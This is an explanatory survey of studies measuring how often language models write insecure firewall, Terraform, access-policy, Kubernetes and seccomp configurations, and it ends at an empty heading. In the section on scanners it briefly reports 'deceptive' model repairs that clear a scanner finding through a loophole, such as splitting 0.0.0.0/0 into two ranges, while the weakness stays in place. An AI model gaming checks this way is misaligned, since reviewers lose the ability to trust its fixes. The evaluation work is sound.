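# How reliable are language models at writing network and sandbox security configurations?

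## What these configurations do and how they go wrong

A configuration is a file or set of rules that tells existing software what to allow, deny or create. Much of computer security depends on configurations. A few dozen lines can determine whether a stranger can reach a company's database or whether a program under test can connect to the internet. Engineers used to write these lines by hand, but many now ask a language model to write them. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text and code from written requests, and the configurations they produce look much like an engineer's work.

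A misconfiguration is a configuration that the software accepts but that weakens security or does something its owner did not intend. Acceptance matters because a rejected file wastes some time but exposes nothing. Researchers who measure how often models produce misconfigurations define errors so differently that the same model can look competent in one study and dangerous in another.

### Five kinds of configuration

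A firewall stands between networks and passes or blocks traffic. It works from an access control list, an ordered list of rules by which a router or firewall permits or blocks traffic. In the syntax of Cisco's routers, one rule might read:

`permit tcp any host 203.0.113.10 eq 443`

This lets any address connect to one machine on port 443, the numbered channel for encrypted web traffic. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the firewall around a server is a "security group", a list of permitted ports and sources. The source can be a range of addresses or, as AWS's *Security group rules* explains, another security group, in which case the rule covers whatever machines belong to that group.

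Infrastructure as code means text files from which a tool creates cloud servers, networks and permissions automatically. Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is the best-known such tool, and this line makes it create a storage area for files:

`resource "aws_s3_bucket" "logs" { bucket = "example-logs" }`

Such files often include the firewall rules and permissions too, so a single file with an error can both create a machine and expose it.

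An access policy states who may do what to which cloud resource. On AWS it goes by the name IAM policy, for identity and access management. A sample in AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* contains, apart from its label, this statement:

`{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": ["iam:Get*", "iam:List*"], "Resource": "*"}`

The asterisks are wildcards. Here they cover every action whose name begins with Get or List, on every resource, so the holder can read the account's permission settings. If the policy used `iam:*` instead, the holder could also create and change policies, and so gain nearly any other access.

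Container settings govern packaged programs that run apart from others while sharing the host's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls memory, files and devices. The settings fix which user the program runs as, which of the host's folders it sees and what it can contact. Kubernetes, a system for running containers in large numbers, groups them into "pods" and controls their traffic through network policies:

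`spec: {podSelector: {}, policyTypes: [Egress]}`

The empty braces select every pod in the namespace (a named division of the system). Since the policy lists no permitted destinations, it blocks all their outgoing connections.

The last kind, the system-call filter, lists the requests that a program may make to the kernel, such as opening a file or starting another program. The Linux version is seccomp. In a filter for Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, an entry looks like this:

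`{"names": ["read", "write"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"}`

### Default deny and least privilege

The effect of these lines depends on what happens to requests that no line mentions. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that a firewall block all inbound and outbound traffic that its policy does not expressly permit. This is usually called default deny, and a list of exceptions to it is an allow-list. A deny-list permits everything except what it names.

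Systems differ in what they allow by default. AWS access policies deny everything until an Allow statement grants access, and a Deny statement overrides any Allow. Docker's standard seccomp profile is also an allow-list, but a broad one that blocks only around 44 of more than 300 system calls. By contrast, Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a pod can make and receive any connection until a policy selects it. AWS security groups admit only the inbound traffic that a rule permits, but a default rule allows all outbound traffic until someone removes it, according to AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases*. A forgotten rule therefore blocks access in some systems and leaves it open in others. When it leaves access open, a reviewer has no incorrect line to find because the error is a missing rule.

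Once a configuration denies everything by default, its writer must decide what to permit. Nearly everyone in the field accepts the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs, but they still disagree about what a task needs. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to confine a 115-line program that checks whether a remote port is open and logs the result. No language model took part. Six developers produced a working filter, all using allow-lists, and no two filters were the same. The shortest dealt with 9 system calls and the longest with 27. Two developers allowed every call that the program makes while starting up, which gave it more access than its job required. One of the two had run the program under a tracing tool and copied out the list of calls. Seven people are too few to estimate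 an error rate, but the variation in their filters shows that a grader who marks a model's filter against a single "correct" answer may be marking it against one expert's preferences.

A sandbox limits the files, network and system functions a program can reach. Engineers assemble many sandboxes from the parts described above, such as a container with a network policy and a seccomp filter. The kernel and the network enforce these configurations as written, including any mistakes. Some mistakes are very small. Adding `seccomp=unconfined` to the command that starts a Docker container turns off the filter. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if no installed network plugin enforces such policies, in which case the policy has no effect. In one example from the Kubernetes documentation, a rule admits only pods that carry the label "client" and are in namespaces belonging to the user alice.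 Adding a single hyphen makes the two conditions alternatives, so the rule admits every pod in alice's namespaces and every pod labelled "client" in the local namespace.

Least privilege is harder to specify when the sandboxed program is an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an ordinary app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can state its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's proper permissions depend on what the user has just typed. An agent told to comment on one issue in a software project needs access only to that issue's page and comment box. They also warn against relying on a model to enforce permissions, since a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. The risk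 is somewhat different when a model writes a configuration, because its randomness has no further effect once the file exists. Any hole in the file is open on every attempt, but someone can look for it before the file is used.

### Five tests of a generated file

Suppose a user asks for a web server that accepts public web traffic and a MySQL database that only the web server may reach. The model returns a Terraform file with four inbound rules:

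| Machine | Port | Permitted source | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 80 (web) | any address | yes |
| Web server | 443 (encrypted web) | any address | yes |
| Web server | 22 (SSH, remote login) | any address | no |
| Database | 3306 (MySQL) | the web server's security group | yes |

Such a file can pass or fail five separate tests.

A configuration has to parse, meaning that its brackets match and a program can read it. The platform then has to accept it, so the resource types and settings it names must exist and its values must be of the right type. Terraform's own validation command partly checks both. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes a check of syntax and internal consistency, including attribute names and value types. The check does not consult the cloud provider, so a file that names a disk image Amazon has withdrawn would pass, as the example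 file does.

The third test is deployment, in which the provider creates the machines. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 153 tasks in CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, all long since superseded. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. The most common error was a parameter that the model had declared but left without a value. The example file doesn't have this error, and AWS builds everything in it.

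The fourth test is whether the result does what the user requested. The example passes this test too, because a visitor can load the site, the site can read from the database, and a connection to the database from anywhere else fails. Benchmarks usually approximate this test by inspecting the generated file. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes how IaC-Eval, an early benchmark for Terraform, compares the resources in the file and the links between them with a specification of what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues had a cloud engineer list the required resources and settings for 51 of their tasks, and on average 25.2% of the six models' final templates contained all of them. This kind of check looks only for required items, so the extra SSH rule in the example would not change the score.

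That rule fails the fifth test, that the file allows only what the task needs, because it lets anyone on the internet try to log in to the web server. An attacker who gets in, with a stolen key or through a flaw in the login software, controls the only machine allowed to connect to the database, so the database rule no longer protects the database even though the rule itself is correct.

The SSH rule is easy to explain. An administrator needs a way in, and AWS's own examples include a rule for port 22 with the administrator's address as the source. The user in this example never gave an address. The file would fail to deploy if the model left that field blank, which is the error Zhang and colleagues encountered most often, but it works if the model fills in "any address".

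Success on one test is a poor guide to success on the next. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) tested Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller open models on 17 tasks. GPT-5.4 had the largest share of files that passed Terraform's validation, 85.3%, but validated files from Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often passed the next step, in which Terraform works out what it would build. WizardCoder 33B, one of the open models, reached 77.8% on validation, but none of its files passed the security scanner Checkov in the main security comparison. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that seven models are too few to establish statistical independence. Even so, the share of configurations that are "valid" or "deployable" is almost no help in judging how many are over-permissive, meaning that they allow requests, connections or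 actions the task does not need.

### Why excess access is hard to detect

Let N be the set of connections that the task needs and A the set that the file allows. The fourth test mainly checks whether the file allows every connection the task needs (N ⊆ A), and the fifth checks whether it allows only those connections (A ⊆ N). The two tests are very different in practice, despite their similar form.

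To check that N lies inside A, a tester goes through the entries in N, of which the example has three. Ordinary use also reveals any entry missing from A. If the file had blocked port 443, the first visitor would have seen an error and somebody would have fixed it within the hour. In a typical case that the Kubernetes documentation warns about, a policy that denies all outgoing traffic also blocks DNS, the service that turns names into addresses, and programs that rely on names stop working at once.

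To check that A lies inside N, the tester has to consider everything outside N. For the web server alone, 65,536 port numbers and about 4.3 billion possible source addresses make some 280 trillion combinations. The user did say that only the web server should reach the database, and a tester can test that with a few connections. But nobody prohibited access to port 22, because nobody was thinking about it. An open port doesn't break the website or cause complaints, so it can stay open for years, and the first person to discover it may be an attacker.

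Excessive blocking can also go unnoticed if it affects parts of a program that seldom run. Two of the developers whom Alhindi and Hallett observed left out the system call that the program needs to exit after an error. Their filters worked in the trial because no error occurred. This kind of mistake becomes apparent once the affected code runs, whereas excessive access doesn't cause the program to fail.

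Complaints also lead authors to loosen rules, because users report what fails and no one asks for a tighter rule. Careful people loosen rules in advance for the same reason. One of the seven developers, for example, allowed an extra call for reading the clock "just to make sure". A model that revises its file in response to deployment errors also gets feedback only on rules that are too tight, unless someone adds a check for excess access.

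### How studies measure error

Researchers have five main ways of measuring error, and each reaches some of the tests better than others.

A scanner, such as Checkov or Trivy, compares the text of a file with a fixed list of security rules and reports each breach as a finding. This takes little enough computation to run on thousands of files, but different scanners report different findings for the same file, and many findings have nothing to do with access. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, the check that files failed most often was about event notifications for storage. Scanners have a rule for SSH open to the world, but if that rule looks only for the range `0.0.0.0/0`, it misses the same opening written as two halves, `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and calls an edit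 "deceptive" when it removes a finding through a gap like this but leaves the weakness in place.

A logic solver compares two policies by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies. This comes closest to a full answer on the fifth test, but only if there is a correct policy to compare against.

An emulated network uses software in place of physical routers and firewalls. The software loads the generated rules and shows which machines can reach which others, so researchers can see the rules' combined effect.

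Live deployment creates the resources in a real cloud account. Zhang and colleagues used an otherwise empty account and cleared it after each run. Deployment shows conclusively whether a configuration passes the third test, but it adds no evidence about the fifth.

Finally, in human judgement, experts read the file or watch its author at work and decide whether each permission serves the task. This is slow, but it is the only one of the five methods that can start from a plain request with no reference answer.

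## Benchmarks of generated infrastructure code

In the simplest controlled studies, a model writes a Terraform or CloudFormation file from a short description of cloud infrastructure, and software grades the file. The first benchmarks checked only whether the file matched the description. Later ones also ran a security scanner on the file, and their results depend heavily on which scanner the researchers chose and how they counted its findings.

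### Matching the request

*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 458 requests for AWS infrastructure. Terraform produced a plan of what each answer would build, and a rule engine compared the plan with an expert's specification of the required resources and settings. GPT-4 did best, solving 19.36% of the tasks on the first try, although it scored 86.6% on a Python programming benchmark. WizardCoder 33B came second with 8.93%.

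To save work, Kon and colleagues wrote specifications that checked only whether a required access role existed and had a non-empty policy. A policy that allowed every action on every resource would therefore have scored the same as a restrictive one.

Scores on these tasks have since risen. In *TerraFormer*, Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models one try at each task, with three worked examples in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.37%, DeepSeek-R1 33.84% and GPT-4.1 25.98%. All three came out in the first half of 2025. Jana and colleagues also built a harder set of 704 tasks from real GitHub files, with a median length of 138 lines, compared with 30 in IaC-Eval. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved only 16.90% of these. It did much better at changing an existing file than at writing a new one, solving 52.03% of 740 editing tasks.

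WizardCoder's 8.93% isn't directly comparable with the 77.8% it scored on validation in a study by Vargas and colleagues. Validation is much easier, and that study used only 17 of the 458 tasks. Vargas and colleagues conclude from the two scores that small models became better at writing Terraform between 2024 and 2026, but both studies tested the same version of WizardCoder, so the difference comes from the tests.

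DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether generated templates deploy on live infrastructure. Across six models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of templates that deployed on the first try ranged from 20.8% (o3-mini) to 30.2% (Claude 3.5). The average was 12.8% on the hardest of the 153 tasks, whose templates run to 200 lines or more. Giving the models several rounds of error messages raised these rates a great deal, which matters for security because only templates that deploy could leave something open.

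### Counting findings

Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov on those deployed templates. On average, the templates passed 75.3% of the checks, but only 8.4% passed every check that applied to them. (This leaves out templates to which no check applied.)

The two figures are compatible. If every check had a 75.3% chance of passing, independently of the others, a template with *n* applicable checks would pass them all with probability 0.753ⁿ, which is about 10% for eight checks and 8% for nine. Real checks are not independent, since a model that omits encryption on one bucket will probably omit it on the next. Still, the calculation shows why large files almost never pass every check, regardless of what the checks cover. Zhang and colleagues describe the failures that cause a template to fail as critical, but their measure counts a missing log the same as an open port. They attribute 55.1% of the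 failures to storage buckets, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and security groups, the only one of the three services that exists purely to control access.

In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (2026), Hase, Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric and its research laboratories recorded the severity of each finding. They gave all 458 IaC-Eval requests to 11 models: five small or older OpenAI models and six open ones, the newest from December 2025. Each model wrote one file per request. If the file failed validation, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in all. With retries, some of the recent models reached validation rates of 80 to 90% even on complex tasks. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, gave most answers from the recent OpenAI models full marks for matching the request.

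Checkov nevertheless reported between about five and fifteen findings per file, depending on the difficulty of the task. The retries could hardly have prevented this, because the error messages contained nothing about security. The totals for five of the models were:

| Model | Version | Info or low | Medium | High | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | July 2024 | 1,693 | 375 | 159 | 2,227 |
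| GPT-4o mini | August 2024 | 2,205 | 503 | 348 | 3,056 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 2,255 | 490 | 258 | 3,003 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 2,990 | 592 | 343 | 3,925 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | November 2025 | 2,663 | 524 | 253 | 3,440 |

About three quarters of the findings carry Checkov's two lowest severity labels, and none of the 11 models produced a finding labelled critical. But GPT-5.1 Codex mini had 253 high-severity findings over 458 requests, or roughly one for every two files.

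A higher total of findings doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes less secure code. CodeLlama 7B had the fewest findings in the table and GPT-5 mini the most, but CodeLlama was also one of the weakest models at the task. Hase and colleagues found that models which put more resources into a file also had more findings, and the newer models put in more. Between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the total rose by 13% while the high-severity count fell by 27%, though with only one file per request this is weak evidence of a trend.

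Hase and colleagues scored each generated file against the benchmark's reference solution. Recall is the share of the reference's resources that appear in the generated file, and precision is the share of the generated file's resources that appear in the reference. GPT-4o mini and CodeLlama had higher precision than newer models, so a larger share of the resources the newer models created were missing from the reference. An unrequested resource may be an encryption key or a log rather than unneeded access, but someone has to review it, and the person who asked for the file may not know it is there.

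Percentages of security checks passed can mislead as badly as totals, because files that don't work can still score well. On Jana and colleagues' GitHub tasks, files by Mistral 7B passed 65.68% of Checkov's checks on average, compared with 55.49% for files by Claude Sonnet 3.7. But 85.23% of Claude's files passed Terraform's validation and only 6.68% of Mistral's did, so almost none of Mistral's files would have worked.

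### Checkov and Trivy on the same files

Vargas and colleagues gave seven models 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. Each model answered each task 30 times, five times under each of six prompts, for a total of 3,570 files. The researchers scanned every valid file with both Checkov and Trivy. The tests cover the models as they stood in May 2026, not later releases. The model labeled Claude Opus 4 in the study appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, based on the endpoint listed.

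Under the prompts with the most detailed security instructions, 92.5% of Claude's valid files passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. Of these 134 files, 31 passed both scanners, 93 passed only Trivy and 10 passed neither. No file from any model passed Checkov but failed Trivy. The choice of scanner also changes how the models compare. On Trivy, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly close to Claude at 79.2%, and GPT-5.4 was far lower at 16.4%. On Checkov, Gemini and GPT-5.4 had similar pass rates, the lowest of the models, at 1.9% and 1.4%.

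The scanners differ partly in what they look for. Checkov's AWS rules amount to a list of good practices, such as encrypting resources, restricting access and logging. Vargas and colleagues used Trivy to identify the more serious weaknesses. A file passed Checkov only if it broke no rules, and passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above.

This difference in the pass mark probably explains much of the gap. In the data of Hase and colleagues, ignoring everything below medium severity would have removed about three quarters of Checkov's findings. The study by Vargas and colleagues also supports this explanation. Files there most often failed the checks for storage event notifications (583 failures), copying a bucket to another region (534) and network traffic logs (229). Under these rules, a private, encrypted bucket fails Checkov if it has no copy in another region.

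Vargas and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks with a single scanner may have overestimated how secure the models' files are, but their own results suggest that such benchmarks could just as easily underestimate it. Judged by Checkov alone, more than three quarters of Claude's files would seem unsafe, although Trivy found nothing it rates as medium or worse in most of those files.

### Findings that open access

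Of the problems that scanners report, the important ones for a sandbox or firewall are those that let somebody in or let a program out. Most of the examples below come from Vargas and colleagues and from *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on nine common weaknesses in scripts that set up servers.

| Finding | Consequence | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A database accepts connections from `0.0.0.0`, meaning any address | Anyone who can reach it over the network can try to connect | Access |
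| A default user has administrator rights | Whoever takes over that account controls the machine | Access |
| A password is empty or written into the file | Anyone who guesses or reads it can log in | Access |
| A network's default security group is unrestricted | Machines left in the group can exchange any traffic | Access |
| A download uses unencrypted HTTP | Someone along the route can alter the software | Data in transit |
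| A network keeps no traffic logs | Investigators have no record after an attack | Logging |
| A bucket sends no event notifications | Nobody hears of a change to its files | Logging |
| A bucket has no copy in another region | A regional failure can destroy the data | Backup |
| A firewall rule has no description | A reviewer must guess its purpose | Labels |

The three most frequent failures in the study by Vargas and colleagues are all in the lower half. Findings there do not make a configuration over-permissive, but they still matter. For example, missing logs can allow a small intrusion to last a long time.

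A file's overall pass or fail does not separate access problems from logging problems. Claude did worst on a private network with two subnets and their routing tables. Only three of its eight valid files for this task passed Trivy, despite the detailed instructions. Vargas and colleagues attribute failures on this task to missing traffic logs and missing restrictions on the default security group. Only the second omission concerns access, so the five failing files could have left their networks too open or could just have lacked traffic logs.

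Even a finding about access may be harmless. Unless its author has written an exception, a rule that matches `0.0.0.0` also flags a public web server, which needs to be open. The high-severity count from Hase and colleagues is therefore only a rough guide to how often models leave something open. They say that the actual risk behind the findings still needs detailed analysis.

Vargas and colleagues ran the security scanner only on files that passed validation, and the strongest models often failed validation on tasks that combined private networks with encryption. GPT-5.4 sometimes had a sound design but wrote an encryption key that depended on a log and a log that depended on the same key, so Terraform could not create either one. These failures leave gaps in the security results for the tasks with the most complicated security settings.

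### Security instructions in the prompt

The prompts in this study came at three levels of guidance. The first described only the task. The second added general advice to encrypt data, block public access and use encrypted connections. The third named individual Checkov and Trivy rules, together with the settings that each one requires. This is how many files from the three largest models passed:

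| Model | Scanner | Task only | General advice | Rules named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 of 134 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 |

The first column, where the prompts didn't mention security, is closest to what an ordinary user gets. Almost no files passed Trivy, and none passed Checkov. Claude's 92.5% comes from prompts that described what the scanners check for, and even with those prompts it failed Checkov more than three-quarters of the time.

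General advice raised Claude's Trivy passes from 4 to 102, and naming the rules added only 22 more. The general advice takes almost no effort to include and requires no knowledge of either scanner, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Naming the rules had drawbacks. Gemini's valid files for this comparison fell from 150 at the first level to 106 at the third. GPT-5.4's passes on Trivy fell by half. Vargas and colleagues explain that the detailed prompts led GPT-5.4 to add encrypted logs, and Trivy could not resolve the logs' links to other resources. If so, some of those failures reflect the scanner's limits more than weaknesses in the files.

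The four small open models hardly responded to guidance at any level. The best of them on Trivy, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, went from no passes to six. Vargas and colleagues also added an example of a secure file to the prompt. At a given level of guidance, this raised or lowered the number of passes by at most four. With the example, between 37 and 52 fewer files from each large model got through Terraform's planning step, mainly because the models declared variables, as the example did, but gave them no value.

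Other work supports the idea that models often fail a rule because they were not given it. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) tested GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on Terraform tasks with policy checks. Some files still failed these checks after rounds of correction, but 79% of the failures could be resolved once the model was given the policy's text. Li and colleagues found that models asked only to write a script rarely warned of its weaknesses, so they added a request to examine the script and report any. When they also supplied definitions of the nine weaknesses, the models trained mainly on code struggled to give a valid answer.

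Instructions work best for rules that are the same for everybody, such as "encrypt every bucket". A scanner's rulebook cannot supply facts about a particular system, such as the administrator's address missing from the earlier SSH example.

### Security-focused training

Researchers have also tried to build such knowledge into the model. Jana and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 14B in two stages. The model first learned from a large collection of Terraform files that had passed automated checks. It then wrote its own files and received a reward based on how far each one got through validation, planning, and a comparison with the request. On IaC-Eval, the share of tasks it solved rose from 15.50% to 31.44%. The average share of Checkov checks passed rose from 58.89% to 69.34%, the highest of any model in the comparison. The much larger Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 67.22%.

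Training improves the results, but most files still fail at least one check. Under the same crude assumption that checks are independent, a file with eight checks would pass all of them about 5% of the time after training, compared with 1% before.

Li and colleagues built the training set GenSIaC to teach a model to point out weaknesses in what it writes or reads. They took 11,000 scripts in which a scanner called GLITCH had found weaknesses. The scripts were for Ansible, Chef and Puppet, which install and configure software on existing servers. The researchers placed a warning comment at each weak spot and trained CodeLlama to write such scripts from a description and to annotate finished ones. For the test, they checked GLITCH's findings by hand and kept 148 scripts with 229 weaknesses.

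The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are correct with the share of weaknesses that receive a warning; 1 is perfect. With the extra training, CodeLlama 13B's score rose from 0.276 to 0.771 for writing scripts and from 0.303 to 0.858 for inspecting them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, without that training, scored 0.549 and 0.592 on the same two tasks. CodeLlama 13B, which is small enough to run on a single server processor, thus scored higher than one of the strongest models of the time, though both are now very old.

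The improvement was uneven and was not largest for access problems. When the model wrote scripts, two of the largest gains were for comments that admit to a defect (0.952) and conditional statements with no default case (0.885), neither of which gives an outsider a way in. For services open to any address, the trained model reached only about 0.55, below GPT-4's 0.744. Training on one tool's scripts also carried over poorly to some other tools. A model trained only on Chef and Puppet barely improved on Ansible, from 0.371 to 0.417 when writing scripts.

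A warning comment is useful when the model lacks the information to fix the problem, as with a password that only the user can choose. But the F1 score measures whether the comment is there, and the comment doesn't change how the script runs. In one example from Li and colleagues, the trained model writes a comment urging the user to remove hard-coded secrets, then sets the password to "secret" on the next line.

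## Generated and human-written infrastructure code compared

The number of scan findings in generated files is hard to interpret on its own, because files written by engineers break many of the same rules. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same scans on both. At equal file size, the models' files had more than three times as many findings per resource as the engineers' files. No other study has compared the two as directly, but the ratio depends heavily on which human-written files Shaw chose and what the prompts asked for.

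### How the comparison worked

A language model drafted the benchmark's 100 requests for cloud infrastructure. Sixty concern a single service, and 40 describe larger systems that combine networks, access rights, databases and monitoring. The requests cover AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Kubernetes.

Nine models answered the requests: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the open models Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. None is among the strongest models in use in December 2026. Opus ran in three reasoning modes and GPT-5 in two, making 12 set-ups in total. The standing instructions told each model to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code. They didn't mention security, though many of the requests did.

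The models produced 1,196 of the 1,200 files because some answers exceeded the maximum output length. Three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) reported 38,803 findings in them. The same scanners then checked 634 human-written templates from public repositories.

The models' files declared between 13 and 36 resources on average, depending on the set-up, compared with about 5 in the human-written files. Comparing findings per file would therefore be unfair to the models, so Shaw divided the findings in each file by the number of resources it declares, a measure called density.

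Even the number of findings per resource is misleading if the files differ in size. Human-written files with one resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.10. One likely reason is that large files contain many minor connecting parts, such as network routes, for which scanners have few rules.

Suppose a model is exactly as careful as the human authors at every size, but eight in ten of its files are large, while eight in ten of theirs are small:

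- Human average: 0.8 × 4.51 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 3.83 findings per resource
- Model average: 0.2 × 4.51 + 0.8 × 1.10 = 1.78 findings per resource

When findings are counted per resource, a difference in file size alone can make the model look twice as safe. This problem also affects the real data. On the larger tasks, the median file from Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.68 findings per resource, while the median human file had 1.00.

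To avoid this, Shaw compared files only with others of similar size:

| Resources declared | Models' density relative to human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 up to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

Averaged over these bands, each of the 12 set-ups had 3.21 to 3.87 times the density of human-written code. Shaw concludes that choosing a different model would make little difference, and suspects that all the models learned to write permissive configurations from public code.

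The narrow range is weaker evidence than it looks. All 12 ratios are divided by the same human baseline, so if that baseline is half what it should be, every ratio is twice as high as it should be and the ratios are still close together. The set-ups also share the same prompts. Phi-3 declared almost no resources that the software could count, so its ratio is based on very few files.

Shaw also warns that reviewers look least carefully at short snippets, where the gap is widest. Large files still have more findings in total. If the ratios apply to the human averages, a generated file with one resource would have about 22 findings (4.51 × 4.9) and one with fifty resources would have about 77 (1.10 × 1.4 × 50).

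### Extended reasoning and step-by-step prompts

Many models can reason at length before answering, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Turning it on for Claude Opus 4.6 reduced findings per resource by 13.2% on the single-service tasks. The reduction on the larger tasks was similar, at 14.2%, but with only 31 pairs of files it was not statistically significant. A reduction of this size would narrow the overall gap between generated and human-written code from 3.5 times to about 3.0.

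A cheaper method is to tell the model in the prompt to reason step by step. This reduced findings by 1.3% on the single-service tasks, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Shaw advises paying for the reasoning mode where one is available.

The evidence for that advice is modest. Extended thinking requires a higher randomness setting than Shaw used for the other modes, so both the mode and the randomness changed. After Shaw corrected for comparing every pair of set-ups, no difference between Opus's three modes remained significant. In a separate statistical model of all the tasks, the step-by-step prompt even had a 27% lower rate of findings than the standard mode. GPT-5 showed no significant change at its high reasoning setting.

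Opus also hardly used the extra reasoning. On the single-service tasks, its median reasoning length was 29 tokens (word fragments) and its median answer length was 886 tokens. On the larger tasks, the medians were 151 tokens for reasoning and 18,533 for answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what prolonged reasoning would achieve. For now, adding general security advice to prompts, as Vargas and colleagues did, looks like the better use of effort.

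### Prompts that asked for insecure settings

Of the 100 requests, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open SSH port, so a model that opens the port is following the request. Another 33 asked for a protective setting, such as a private storage bucket. Only the remaining 15 described what the system should do and left security to the model.

The first version of the paper wrongly described all the requests as being of this last kind. Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher with no connection to the project, found the error in the published data and sorted the requests independently. The two classifications agree on 75 of the 100. These are the density ratios under each, with the number of generated files in brackets:

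| The prompt asked for | Shaw's classification | Chauhan's classification |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 3.72 (543) | 3.73 (532) |
| A protective setting | 2.39 (307) | 3.38 (362) |
| Function only | 4.01 (149) | 2.50 (103) |
| All prompts | 3.50 (999) | 3.50 (999) |

Even with the insecure requests left out, every set-up stays above the human baseline, at 2.40 to 3.87 times that baseline under Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 times under Chauhan's. The insecure requests therefore do not fully explain the difference.

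The third row is the most relevant to ordinary users, who rarely specify security settings in either direction, but it is also the least certain. It covers about 9 to 12 files per set-up, and reclassifying a few requests changes the ratio from 4.01 to 2.50. Depending on the classification, models do either worst or best when left to their own defaults. Shaw therefore makes no claim about how secure those defaults are.

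### The human baseline

*GenIaC SecBench* takes its human-written files from three public repositories, according to the dataset's page. Two are collections of AWS CloudFormation examples, and the third is IaC-Eval, for which Kon and colleagues supplied a sample solution to each task. None of the three is a collection of code that engineers wrote under deadline for their employers.

AWS's *Working with CloudFormation templates* warns that the AWS samples are not ready for production, but says that each passes a basic set of security rules, with some exceptions. This screening should reduce the number of findings under another set of rules, which would make the models look worse by comparison. On the other hand, teaching examples may omit encryption and logs to stay short, and each omission adds findings. Shaw says that the bias could run in either direction.

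Shaw's collection of human-written files is probably also smaller than it looks, because many templates may be in it twice. In the main AWS repository, contributors write each template in YAML and AWS automatically generates a JSON copy. The collection includes 198 YAML files and 188 JSON files, with nearly the same average size and density. Duplicates wouldn't change the ratios much, but they would make the results seem more certain than they are.

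All three repositories deal with AWS, while the generated files also cover other platforms. In *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) found that human-written Terraform files failed 23.5% of checks on AWS, 36% on Google Cloud and 41% on Azure. Some of the gap that Shaw attributes to models may therefore come from the choice of cloud.

### Miscounted resources

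Another problem with the 4.9 times figure is that the software undercounted the resources in some generated files. It counted an average of 0.90 resources per CloudFormation file, although every valid template must declare at least one. Undercounting resources inflates the number of findings per resource, so generated CloudFormation files appear to have 18.66 and Kubernetes files 29.11, compared with 4.60 for Terraform. Shaw therefore warns against comparing these formats.

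The size-matched comparison still included such files. It covers 999 generated files, but the whole benchmark has only 836 in Terraform and 120 in Azure's own format, so at least 43 must be CloudFormation or Kubernetes files. Undercounting puts a file in a band of smaller files and inflates its density, so it would distort the ratio most in the single-resource band.

Terraform's handling of storage buckets could distort the same band. In current versions, blocking public access to a bucket and choosing its encryption each require a separate resource, whereas in CloudFormation both are settings inside the bucket. A well-protected Terraform bucket therefore counts as several resources, and one that counts as a single resource has neither setting configured. More than half of the human-written files are CloudFormation.

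In a rough check limited to Terraform files, generated files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and human-written files 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. The generated files were larger on average (23 resources compared with 2), which should have lowered their findings per resource, so the ratio would probably be higher for files of similar size. This supports the view that generated files do have more findings, but the size of the gap remains very uncertain.

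### Findings about access

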